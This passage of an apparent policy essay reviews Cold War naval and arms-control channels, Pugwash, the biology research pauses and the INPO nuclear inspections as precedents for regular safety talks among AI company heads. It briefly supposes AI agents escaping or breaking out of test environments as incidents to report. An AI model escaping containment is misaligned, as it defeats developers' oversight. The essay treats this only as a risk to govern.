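The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow the next month. As Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow, turned down the lavish outings and discussed the incidents. Without a fixed date, the Americans would have had to ask for a meeting when they least wanted to be seen in Moscow.

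In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and said they stopped.

The agreement did not cover every dispute, and meetings did not always prevent incidents. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. In June 2016 the American and Russian navies held their yearly meeting in Naples, but Stars and Stripes (2016) reported several aggressive encounters over the previous year, including two in the Mediterranean within about a month of its report.

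### A private commission on treaties

The **Standing Consultative Commission**, which the two governments set up in December 1972, had a more delicate job than the naval reviews. Its members discussed whether each side was obeying the new treaties on nuclear missiles and on defences against them. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), a paper released under the CIA's name, lists eight sessions in the first three years, lasting from 17 to 79 days.

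By the summer of 1974 the commissioners had agreed on how each side would dismantle or replace old weapons and notify the other. They also discussed suspected violations. In the mid-1970s the Americans complained that the Soviets were operating an air-defence radar during missile tests in a way the treaty might forbid, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviets complained about shelters that hid American missile silos, and the Americans eventually changed them.

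Neither side could publish the proceedings unless both commissioners agreed, according to FAS's *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations*. According to the American paper of 1976, this privacy made the exchanges more frank. The privacy also meant that the public had to take the commissioners' word for how well the commission worked, and critics of private talks between companies would object for the same reason.

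The commission failed in its hardest case. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside it could help run a nationwide defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The Americans raised the matter in the commission, President Reagan publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, and for years the two sides repeated their positions. Mikhail Gorbachev's government stopped construction in 1987, but Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, did not admit to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty until October 1989.

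The two kinds of case differ in how much an honest answer would have required. Switching off a radar during tests or changing a shelter was easy. An honest answer about Krasnoyarsk would have required the Soviet commissioner to admit that his government had knowingly built something illegal, and he had no authority to admit that or to tear the radar down. The American commissioner also worked under instructions approved by the president. More meetings in Geneva would not have helped, because the decision was up to the commissioners' superiors.

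This is a good argument for involving company heads when a dispute is about something expensive, since their safety researchers cannot withdraw a model. But it also suggests limits to what the heads could achieve, because the Soviet leadership knew about the dispute for years before it gave way.

### Notices by the thousand

In 1983 a group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in the United States and the Soviet Union that would watch for nuclear dangers around the clock and help to manage crises. The **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers** that the two governments agreed on in September 1987 had a more modest role. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Their staff pass on the notices that treaties require, and technicians test the link every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and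 Zhukov, 2023).

Most notices are routine. Under a 1988 agreement, for instance, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. A radar operator who sees the missile rise then has a reason to think it is a test. The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviets in its first year. From 2017 to 2022, the two countries exchanged about 12,900 notices, or about six a day, under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Both sides sent more notices in 2022, the year Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, than in the year before.

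Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and by 2026 no treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. But the launch notices continued, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Miscalculation*. They find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, while broader and more intrusive schemes, such as a planned joint American and Russian centre for exchanging launch data, have often failed.

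Gottemoeller and Zhukov offer two incidents as evidence that the centres reduce danger. On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's own link to Moscow was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The other incident was in 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible attack. Norway had warned the Russian foreign ministry, but the warning never reached the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert.

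Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre was inside the defence ministry, but it can't be tested. Even if they are wrong, Norway's warning was useless because it went to the wrong office. An AI company would make the same mistake if it emailed a rival's press department about escaped agents.

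### When nobody answers

In 1998 China and the United States opened a hotline between their leaders and signed an agreement for military officers to meet and discuss safety at sea and in the air. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats, including Ambassador Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials, who did not take their calls. China held the crew for 11 days. Officers did not discuss the collision under the 1998 agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam.

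Another attempt at contact failed in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Officials in Beijing may have had several reasons for staying silent. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government that is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. An official who answers a call before the leadership has settled on a position takes a personal risk. Refusing a call is also a low-risk way to show anger. Pedrozo argues that the two countries want different things from any agreement at sea, because Washington considers its spy flights near China lawful and Beijing considers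 them a threat. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, both wanted to sail freely worldwide, so they could agree on rules for doing it.

A hotline for AI incidents between the two governments, or between companies, could fail for the same reasons. After an accident, a company's lawyers may tell everyone to say nothing, since any admission could be used in a lawsuit. The Risk Reduction Centers partly avoid this problem because both governments agree on the form of each notice beforehand and authorise their staff to send it without asking a leader each time. AI companies could similarly decide in advance that a duty engineer will report a break-out from a test environment within, say, an hour.

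### How much credit the channels deserve

It is unclear how much the Incidents at Sea Agreement contributed to the fall in naval incidents from 100 to 40 a year, because other things also changed in 1972. The two navies signed it during a summit at which their countries' leaders also agreed to limit nuclear missiles. Leaders who wanted calmer relations could have ordered their captains to avoid incidents without an agreement. The Soviet navy also had its own reasons for caution. In 1971 a Soviet officer told an American negotiator that the navy had put inexperienced men in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships and was worried about what they might do.

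Danger can also fall without any talks. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's history of the naval incidents in *Book Reviews*, writes that more than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s in clashes over spy flights around the Soviet Union, and that those flights became less common after 1960 because satellites could do much of the work. McKinney calls Winkler fair-minded but complains that he used virtually no Russian sources, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on his account of which side misbehaved and which side stopped. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, the historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation.

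The best evidence for the channel comes from the years when relations were bad. The old harassment at sea flared up in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and again in 1983, but both times the Americans complained through the navy channel and things improved. This suggests that good relations alone had not kept the ships apart. In his dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, Winkler found that direct contact between the navies did more to change their behavior than ordinary diplomacy, which had carried protests about such incidents for decades with mixed results.

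The agreement therefore probably deserves a good part of the credit, though nobody can say how much. It is harder to separate the effect of the talks from that of the rules, because at the reviews officers compared what their ships had done with a written list of what they had promised not to do. The American and Chinese officers had meetings but no such list, and Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement* describes their arrangement as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". The comparison is imperfect because the countries' interests also differed, but it suggests that company heads should agree early on a few rules to review.

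The case for the Risk Reduction Centers is weaker. Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has reason to favor them, yet she and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that the centers have helped prevent an accidental nuclear war. The thousands of notices delivered show that the communication link works, but not how many of the launches they announced would have caused alarm without it.

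### What carries over to AI companies

The routine is the easiest part to copy. Companies could test an emergency line every day and agree on a short form for reporting incidents. Any notices of large training runs could go through the same system. The system would have to be shared, because separate lines between each pair of five companies would mean ten lines.

AI companies could also adopt a fixed yearly or quarterly review and follow Weinel's advice to stay away from secrets. The 1972 negotiators signed an agreement that left out what they could not settle, such as the fixed minimum distances between ships that the Soviets wanted and the Americans refused. Companies that cannot agree on a pause could still agree to report break-outs.

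Nixon and Brezhnev backed the naval agreement but left its annual meetings to admirals and specialists. Leaders' use of the hotline in 1967 was too erratic to show that more contact between them would have made anyone safer. The record therefore supports a somewhat different arrangement from monthly meetings of Altman, Amodei and the other company heads. The heads might meet to set up the channel and again when a dispute is too expensive for their staff to settle, and senior safety staff could handle the rest.

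The AI industry lacks some of the conditions that helped the navies. A captain could see whether a Soviet ship still came too close, but Anthropic cannot see what OpenAI's agents do inside a locked test. A review between companies would depend on honest reporting, except when an accident affects somebody else's systems. Nuclear rivals also had inspections and satellites to help them check promises about weapons.

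The two governments commanded their own forces, and no antitrust law stopped them from agreeing to keep those forces apart. A company head can also give orders, but the company is subject to courts and regulators. Even from a notice that a large training run is about to begin, a competitor might infer when to expect the next product.

The largest difference between the navies and the AI companies is in what each side fears from an accident. A collision between warships could have started a war that destroyed both countries, so each navy had a strong reason to help the other avoid collisions. An accident at an AI company may first harm an outsider like Hugging Face, and a rival may even gain customers from the scandal. The heads of the leading companies say they fear a catastrophe that would spare nobody. If they mean it, they have much the same reason to talk as the navies did. But the admirals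 had already seen damaged ships, while the company heads have to believe in a disaster that has not happened yet.

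## Whether talk lowers danger: meetings among scientists

Since 1939, scientists have tried several times to restrain a dangerous technology by talking to each other. That spring, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job and no government backing, asked rival physicists to hold back research that could lead to an atomic weapon. He failed because one laboratory refused. Biologists managed to pause some of their work in 1974 and 2012, but they had far less money at stake than an AI company has.

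### One laboratory refuses

In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron, a particle found in atoms, could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, they could split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results from Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a bomb very unlikely and replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*.

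On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was working on the same problem in Paris, but said only that a cable might follow if the Americans decided on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, without mentioning secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

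Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's decision, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

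Two prominent British physicists and a competing team in Washington promised to support the proposal, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie's team replied that it was "very reasonable but comes too late", then said they would publish.

They had several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team feared that somebody would break the pact and overtake them, making it hard to raise money for nuclear power. An American news report had wrongly suggested that the Washington team had already beaten them. They also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were behind the plan. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more plausible. This favours having company heads make such requests themselves, though a letter from someone more famous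 would still not have funded Joliot-Curie's research.

In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and the Columbia group gave up and published too. A single refusal ended the plan, because the others would have lost credit for their discoveries without keeping anything secret.

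### Secrecy among allies

A year later, the same idea of withholding results worked. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

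In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would show sensitive papers to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody lost credit. Within weeks it controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help.

By then German troops were chasing the remains of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The physicists asked to join were also now all on one side, with no Germans among them. The success of 1940 shows that competing laboratories can keep information from a common enemy, but not that they can hold back the technology, since the Americans went on to build the bomb. Soviet physicists guessed the reason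 for the silence when they noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals.

### The Pugwash meetings

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village where the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton had an estate. Two years earlier, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had called for scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had quit the American bomb project during the Second World War, helped organise the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences, which still take place, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

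In theory, participants attended the meetings as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how Soviet and Chinese officials chose their countries' delegates and told them what line to take. Some of the Americans also had close ties to their government, including Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger.

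Much of the useful talk happened over lunch or on sightseeing trips. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, describes a lunch in Cambridge, England, in 1962. A Soviet general mentioned a friend, a division commander, who might fire his nuclear weapons without permission if his troops were about to be wiped out. Brennan, an American strategist, asked what would happen if the weapons had combination locks and only a distant headquarters knew the combination. The general wasn't interested, but Lev Artsimovich, who ran Soviet research on fusion power, studied a sketch of the idea for about half a minute, pointed out that the headquarters would become a tempting target, and took the sketch home.

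It is not known whether the sketch affected Soviet weapons. Still, it is a good example of the kind of information a company head could safely share with a rival. A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch makes both sides safer, and explaining the principle reveals very little about the weapon.

### The test ban of 1963

The London Pugwash meeting of September 1962 left an unusually clear paper trail. Washington and Moscow had been trying for years to agree on a nuclear test ban, but an underground test can look like an earthquake. Two British scientists suggested unstaffed stations that would record tremors automatically. Three weeks after the meeting, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the Soviet leader offered to accept two or three of these stations on the territory of each nuclear power. He was encouraged that scientists from both countries liked the idea.

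Kennedy replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the suggestion was interesting, but he wanted many more stations and visits by inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. The two leaders still disagreed, although the idea had reached both of them from a private conference within five weeks.

Informal talk may have made the disagreement worse. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalled a Soviet minister asking that October whether Washington could accept two or three inspections. Khrushchev came to believe the Americans had said yes. He felt cheated when he offered that number in December and Kennedy wanted more.

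The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August 1963 bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It leaves underground tests legal, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains, so it needed neither the automatic stations nor the inspectors. The treaty that admirers often credit to Pugwash therefore lacks the best-documented Pugwash idea. The idea may have helped keep the negotiations going, but the Cuban missile crisis had also badly frightened both leaders, and the public was angry about radioactive fallout. John Krige, one of the historians in Evangelista and colleagues' forum, notes that even the State Department's short history links the treaty to public concern about fallout.

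### The missile-defence treaty of 1972

The case for Pugwash is stronger on missile defence. In *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on scientists and peace movements, Evangelista argues that the meetings helped persuade Soviet leaders to limit weapons that shoot down incoming missiles.

American scientists had two objections to such defences. If one country built them, the other would build more missiles to get through. And in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only the few missiles the enemy had left. Many Soviet scientists found these objections strange, since defences seemed harmless. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but had become sympathetic by the end of the year. During that time he attended smaller meetings with Americans he had met through Pugwash. A joint study group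 first met that June, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)* describes it as informal and off the record. In *Arms Control Physics*, the physicist von Hippel credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, tests Evangelista's account one step at a time and finds strong evidence that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds, but weak evidence that those scientists changed their government's. The scientists knew people close to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but few records survive of what anyone advised him. Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than he hoped, according to notes of an interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. Premier Kosygin angrily rejected the case against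 missile defences when President Johnson's team made it to him in June 1967, three years after Millionshchikov had accepted it.

Soviet leaders may have concluded that their defences did not work, in which case they lost almost nothing by giving them up. Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' argument was crucial. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that President Nixon's team used the treaty to pursue several aims, and that one common aim of arms control is to gain an advantage over the other side.

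In a report of September 1972, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with leading to six treaties, including the test ban and the missile-defence treaty. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) reproduces the list. Millionshchikov had good reason to overstate Pugwash's influence, because he wrote the report to persuade the Soviet state to keep supporting his group.

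Pugwash probably contributed to the 1972 treaty by familiarizing people whom Soviet leaders respected with an argument that was new to them. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, describe its overall impact on world politics as "modest". But Pugwash cost so little that even a small chance of helping with a treaty justified the expense. Its American branch sought $50,000 for 1963 and operated on about half that in most years, according to Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

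The weak point in Evangelista's account is the step from scientist to ruler, and talks between company heads would not need that step.

### Working inside the other side's laboratories

In the 1980s American officials often said that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three earthquake-monitoring stations around each country's main test site. The agreement was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By mid-July American scientists had installed instruments in Kazakhstan, setting up what the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) called the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site.

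The private scientists could move this fast because the project suited Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who had stopped Soviet nuclear tests the year before and wanted the United States to follow. One American seismologist, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*, had "a strong suspicion" that the Soviets' reasons were not just scientific, but thought the experiments worth doing anyway. After the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions.

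The project weakened an argument against a test ban but did not bring one about. Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents in the United States exaggerated the uncertainties of monitoring because they wanted to keep testing. The United States tested until 1992, and the complete ban that countries signed in 1996 has still not come into force. Embedded evaluators at AI companies might have a similar effect by showing that outsiders can check a promise to pause. A company that still refused would then have to give its real reason.

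The nuclear weapons laboratories went further after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore exchanged visits with their counterparts from two formerly secret Russian cities. Both sides had designed weapons to destroy the other's country, and both now worried about unpaid Russian scientists and badly guarded uranium and plutonium. From 1994 specialists from the laboratories worked together on fences, sensors and record-keeping, and within months they had improved security at a building in Moscow that held weapons-grade uranium. Government negotiators had been much slower, partly because they argued over access that the scientists could arrange with colleagues they knew.

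The new locks made theft harder, though nobody can say whether they prevented one. The scientists had permission from both governments and funding from the American one, and the two sides were no longer racing each other. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, after it seized Crimea.

### Biologists stop their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years new methods had made it fairly easy to join DNA from different organisms into what biologists call *recombinant DNA*.

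In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

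The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers drew up their own principles 42 years later. Many at the 1975 meeting wanted to get back to work, and they disagreed about the risks. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill, which helped make them take the decision seriously. The group agreed to match the precautions to the danger. The safest experiments could go ahead on an ordinary bench, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The group continued to rule out a few experiments.

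The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules in June 1976. It began to relax them within three years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than Berg's group had feared. James Watson came to regret signing the letter. But the pause had lasted only seven months, and nobody could have known in 1974 that the fears would prove excessive.

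### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After a public outcry, 39 flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such work for 60 days.

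The researchers stopped for a year and three days, choosing to wait because governments needed more than two months to decide what precautions to require. On 23 January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over in countries that had settled their rules. Scientists with American funding had to wait for the US government, which published its new review procedure the following month.

This shows that a voluntary pause can outlast its deadline, but the pause was very narrow. It covered work that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, while vaccine research and most other flu research continued. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments, and they published the results in the spring and summer of 2012, while the pause was still in force. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for similar experiments on flu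 and two other viruses. That halt lasted until December 2017.

### Why stopping was easier for biologists

A university laboratory on a research grant can usually keep paying its staff during a pause. Its scientists may lose the chance to publish first, which matters a great deal to them, but they can work on something else. An AI company that pauses still has to pay for its data centres, and its customers can switch to a competitor within a day. Its investors have put in billions of dollars because they expect it to grow.

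The biologists also depended on a few public funders. A university that ignored the 1976 rules risked losing its NIH grants, and no single funder has that power over Google, Meta and OpenAI. Biologists also had less reason to cheat than AI companies do. A scientist gains little from a secret experiment, because the rewards come from publishing it, while a company can train a model in secret and profit from using it internally.

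Commercial pressure reached biology soon after Asilomar. Herbert Boyer, who had also signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The NIH rules did not legally bind private companies, though most said they would follow them. Early in 1977, a university team in San Francisco was racing one at Harvard to copy the gene for insulin, which promised fame and a valuable drug. The San Francisco scientists used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier, but the episode did not become public for months. The rules were less than a year old, and the scientists stood to gain far less than AI companies do now.

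Companies do sometimes restrain themselves together. Gene-synthesis companies, for example, have agreed to screen their customers' orders for dangerous DNA. But the pauses of 1974 and 2012 provide little evidence about whether OpenAI and Google could pause. They are better evidence that companies could take the smaller step of putting off one clearly described type of experiment until they have agreed on precautions.

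### Self-appointed, narrow and useful to governments

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. The people who stood to gain from the research had decided how much risk their neighbours should bear. The following summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory and halted the riskier work for several months. A panel of local residents studied the question and recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards. The public proved capable of judging the matter, and involving it delayed Harvard only briefly. Flu researchers repeated the mistake in 2013, when they decided among themselves to end their pause.

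The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons off the agenda, because they wanted to reach agreement in a few days. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly setting up a huge biological weapons programme that included genetically altered germs. A wider agenda would probably not have exposed the programme, but the meeting's careful rules on laboratory accidents did nothing about this greater danger. At Pugwash, Japanese scientists objected that the Americans and Soviets were discussing how to make nuclear deterrence stable instead of how to abolish the weapons. If company heads meet, they too may prefer topics that do not affect their main business.

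Talking about a danger can also spread it. In April 1939 a paper by scientists who were mainly interested in nuclear power prompted others to warn their governments about a bomb. Partly for this reason, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts to keep technical details out of the discussion.

Governments used Pugwash for their own purposes. According to work that Evangelista and colleagues review, China sent delegates partly to hide its nuclear ambitions, and withdrew around the time of its first nuclear test in 1964. Krige replies that Western delegates served national purposes too, and that officials in Washington did not need to brief Wiesner because he already thought as they did. Government interest could also be useful. One Soviet participant was a KGB agent, and Rani reports Evangelista's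 suggestion that he could have passed the discussions straight to the country's leaders. If he did, his reports may have included the Americans' argument against missile defences.

China's example is the more worrying one for AI. The head of a company could attend every meeting, speak warmly about caution and use the goodwill to keep regulators away while the company trained its next model as fast as before.

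## Whether talk lowers danger: agreements among company heads

Inspecting companies before their heads meet makes it easier to catch a head who praises caution in meetings but ignores it at work. American nuclear power companies have done this since the 1980s. Inspectors grade every plant, and the chief executives hear each other's grades at a private meeting once a year. This is the closest precedent for regular talks among the heads of AI companies. Reactor makers, chemical manufacturers and gene-synthesis companies have also tried to manage shared dangers, with more mixed results.

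### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody, but the public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. A presidential commission called for strict regulation and told the industry to police itself. That December the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the **Institute of Nuclear Power Operations** (INPO), a nonprofit that all of them joined.

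Nuclear industry leaders had realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against every other plant. One of them, named Lee, said that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (quoted in NEI 1999). *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees, gave the first detailed account of the industry self-regulation that followed and treats it as a surprising success.

INPO visits each site about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, describes teams of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other power companies for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing up and reviewing what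 they found. They also watch the operators handle simulated emergencies.

The company's chief executive then receives a grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). At a conference, usually in November, INPO's president meets the chief executives privately and reveals every site's grade. Any chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting. The oil spill commission quotes one chief executive as saying that this gets the top of the industry "focused on the poor performer". The others may offer to lend that company staff. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

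The companies share a great deal with each other, but they keep cost and sales data to themselves and promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO removes a plant's name before passing on its lessons to the others. It also doesn't lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards, and an industry representative told the oil spill commission that those standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do well to avoid lobbying.

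A low rating also costs a company money, because the mutual insurer that covers the companies' plants can see INPO's ratings and charges less for plants with good ones. No company has tried leaving INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

### Three years at Peach Bottom

Private criticism did not work on Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and met him privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled a reactor's control rods. Late that year the grade improved to 4.

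On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty. The company had hired engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional, and these engineers had complained to management without success before going to the NRC. In later interviews, staff described video games, fights with rubber bands and paper balls, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

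The company's leaders still blamed the plant. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, reprimanded them. His spokesman called it the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO inspected again that month and rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented the results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

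In January 1988 Pate bypassed the chief executive and wrote to the board. He said that operators had become scapegoats while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for the failure, and he asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin (1988), writing for Philadelphia Electric, forwarded the letter to the NRC and commented that it raised "no new substantive issues", though he accepted that management was fully responsible. According to the oil spill commission, INPO helped bring about the firing of the company's leadership that year, which the commission considers formative in establishing INPO's authority.

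Peach Bottom got new leadership more than three years after the first warning. INPO had warned the right people from the start, but they were themselves the problem. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that an INPO rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom had permission to run for more than a year after its first 5. An order from the regulator and a letter to the board eventually brought the change.

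Talks between the heads of AI companies could fail in the same way if one of them did not want to listen. Outside evaluators would then need a way to reach the company's board, and the board committees that the White House accord requires could provide one. But a board is not always in charge. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he was back within a week.

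### How much was INPO's doing

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants went a year without an automatic shutdown, INPO reports. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

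INPO wasn't responsible for all of this. After Three Mile Island, operators began planning to run plants for 18 months between refuelling stops instead of 12, which raises output without making anything safer. If refuelling takes two months, a plant that runs for 12 months between stops is idle 14% of the time (2 months out of 14), and one that runs for 18 months is idle 10% of the time (2 out of 20). This change alone would account for about 4 of the 28 percentage points. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that plants also ran more when states opened their electricity markets to competition and a few companies bought up many reactors.

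Automatic shutdowns are a better measure of safety, because each one puts severe stress on the equipment. *Learning by Accident?*, by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, estimated how likely a running plant was to stop unexpectedly before and after the accident. The risk fell substantially after what they call efforts led by the NRC. But the NRC tightened its rules at about the time the industry founded INPO, and every company joined INPO. Because no group of plants had the stricter rules without INPO's inspections, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

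People connected with INPO make fairly modest claims for it. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place gives the power companies' own teams most of the credit. James Ellis, a former president of INPO, wrote in a presentation that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

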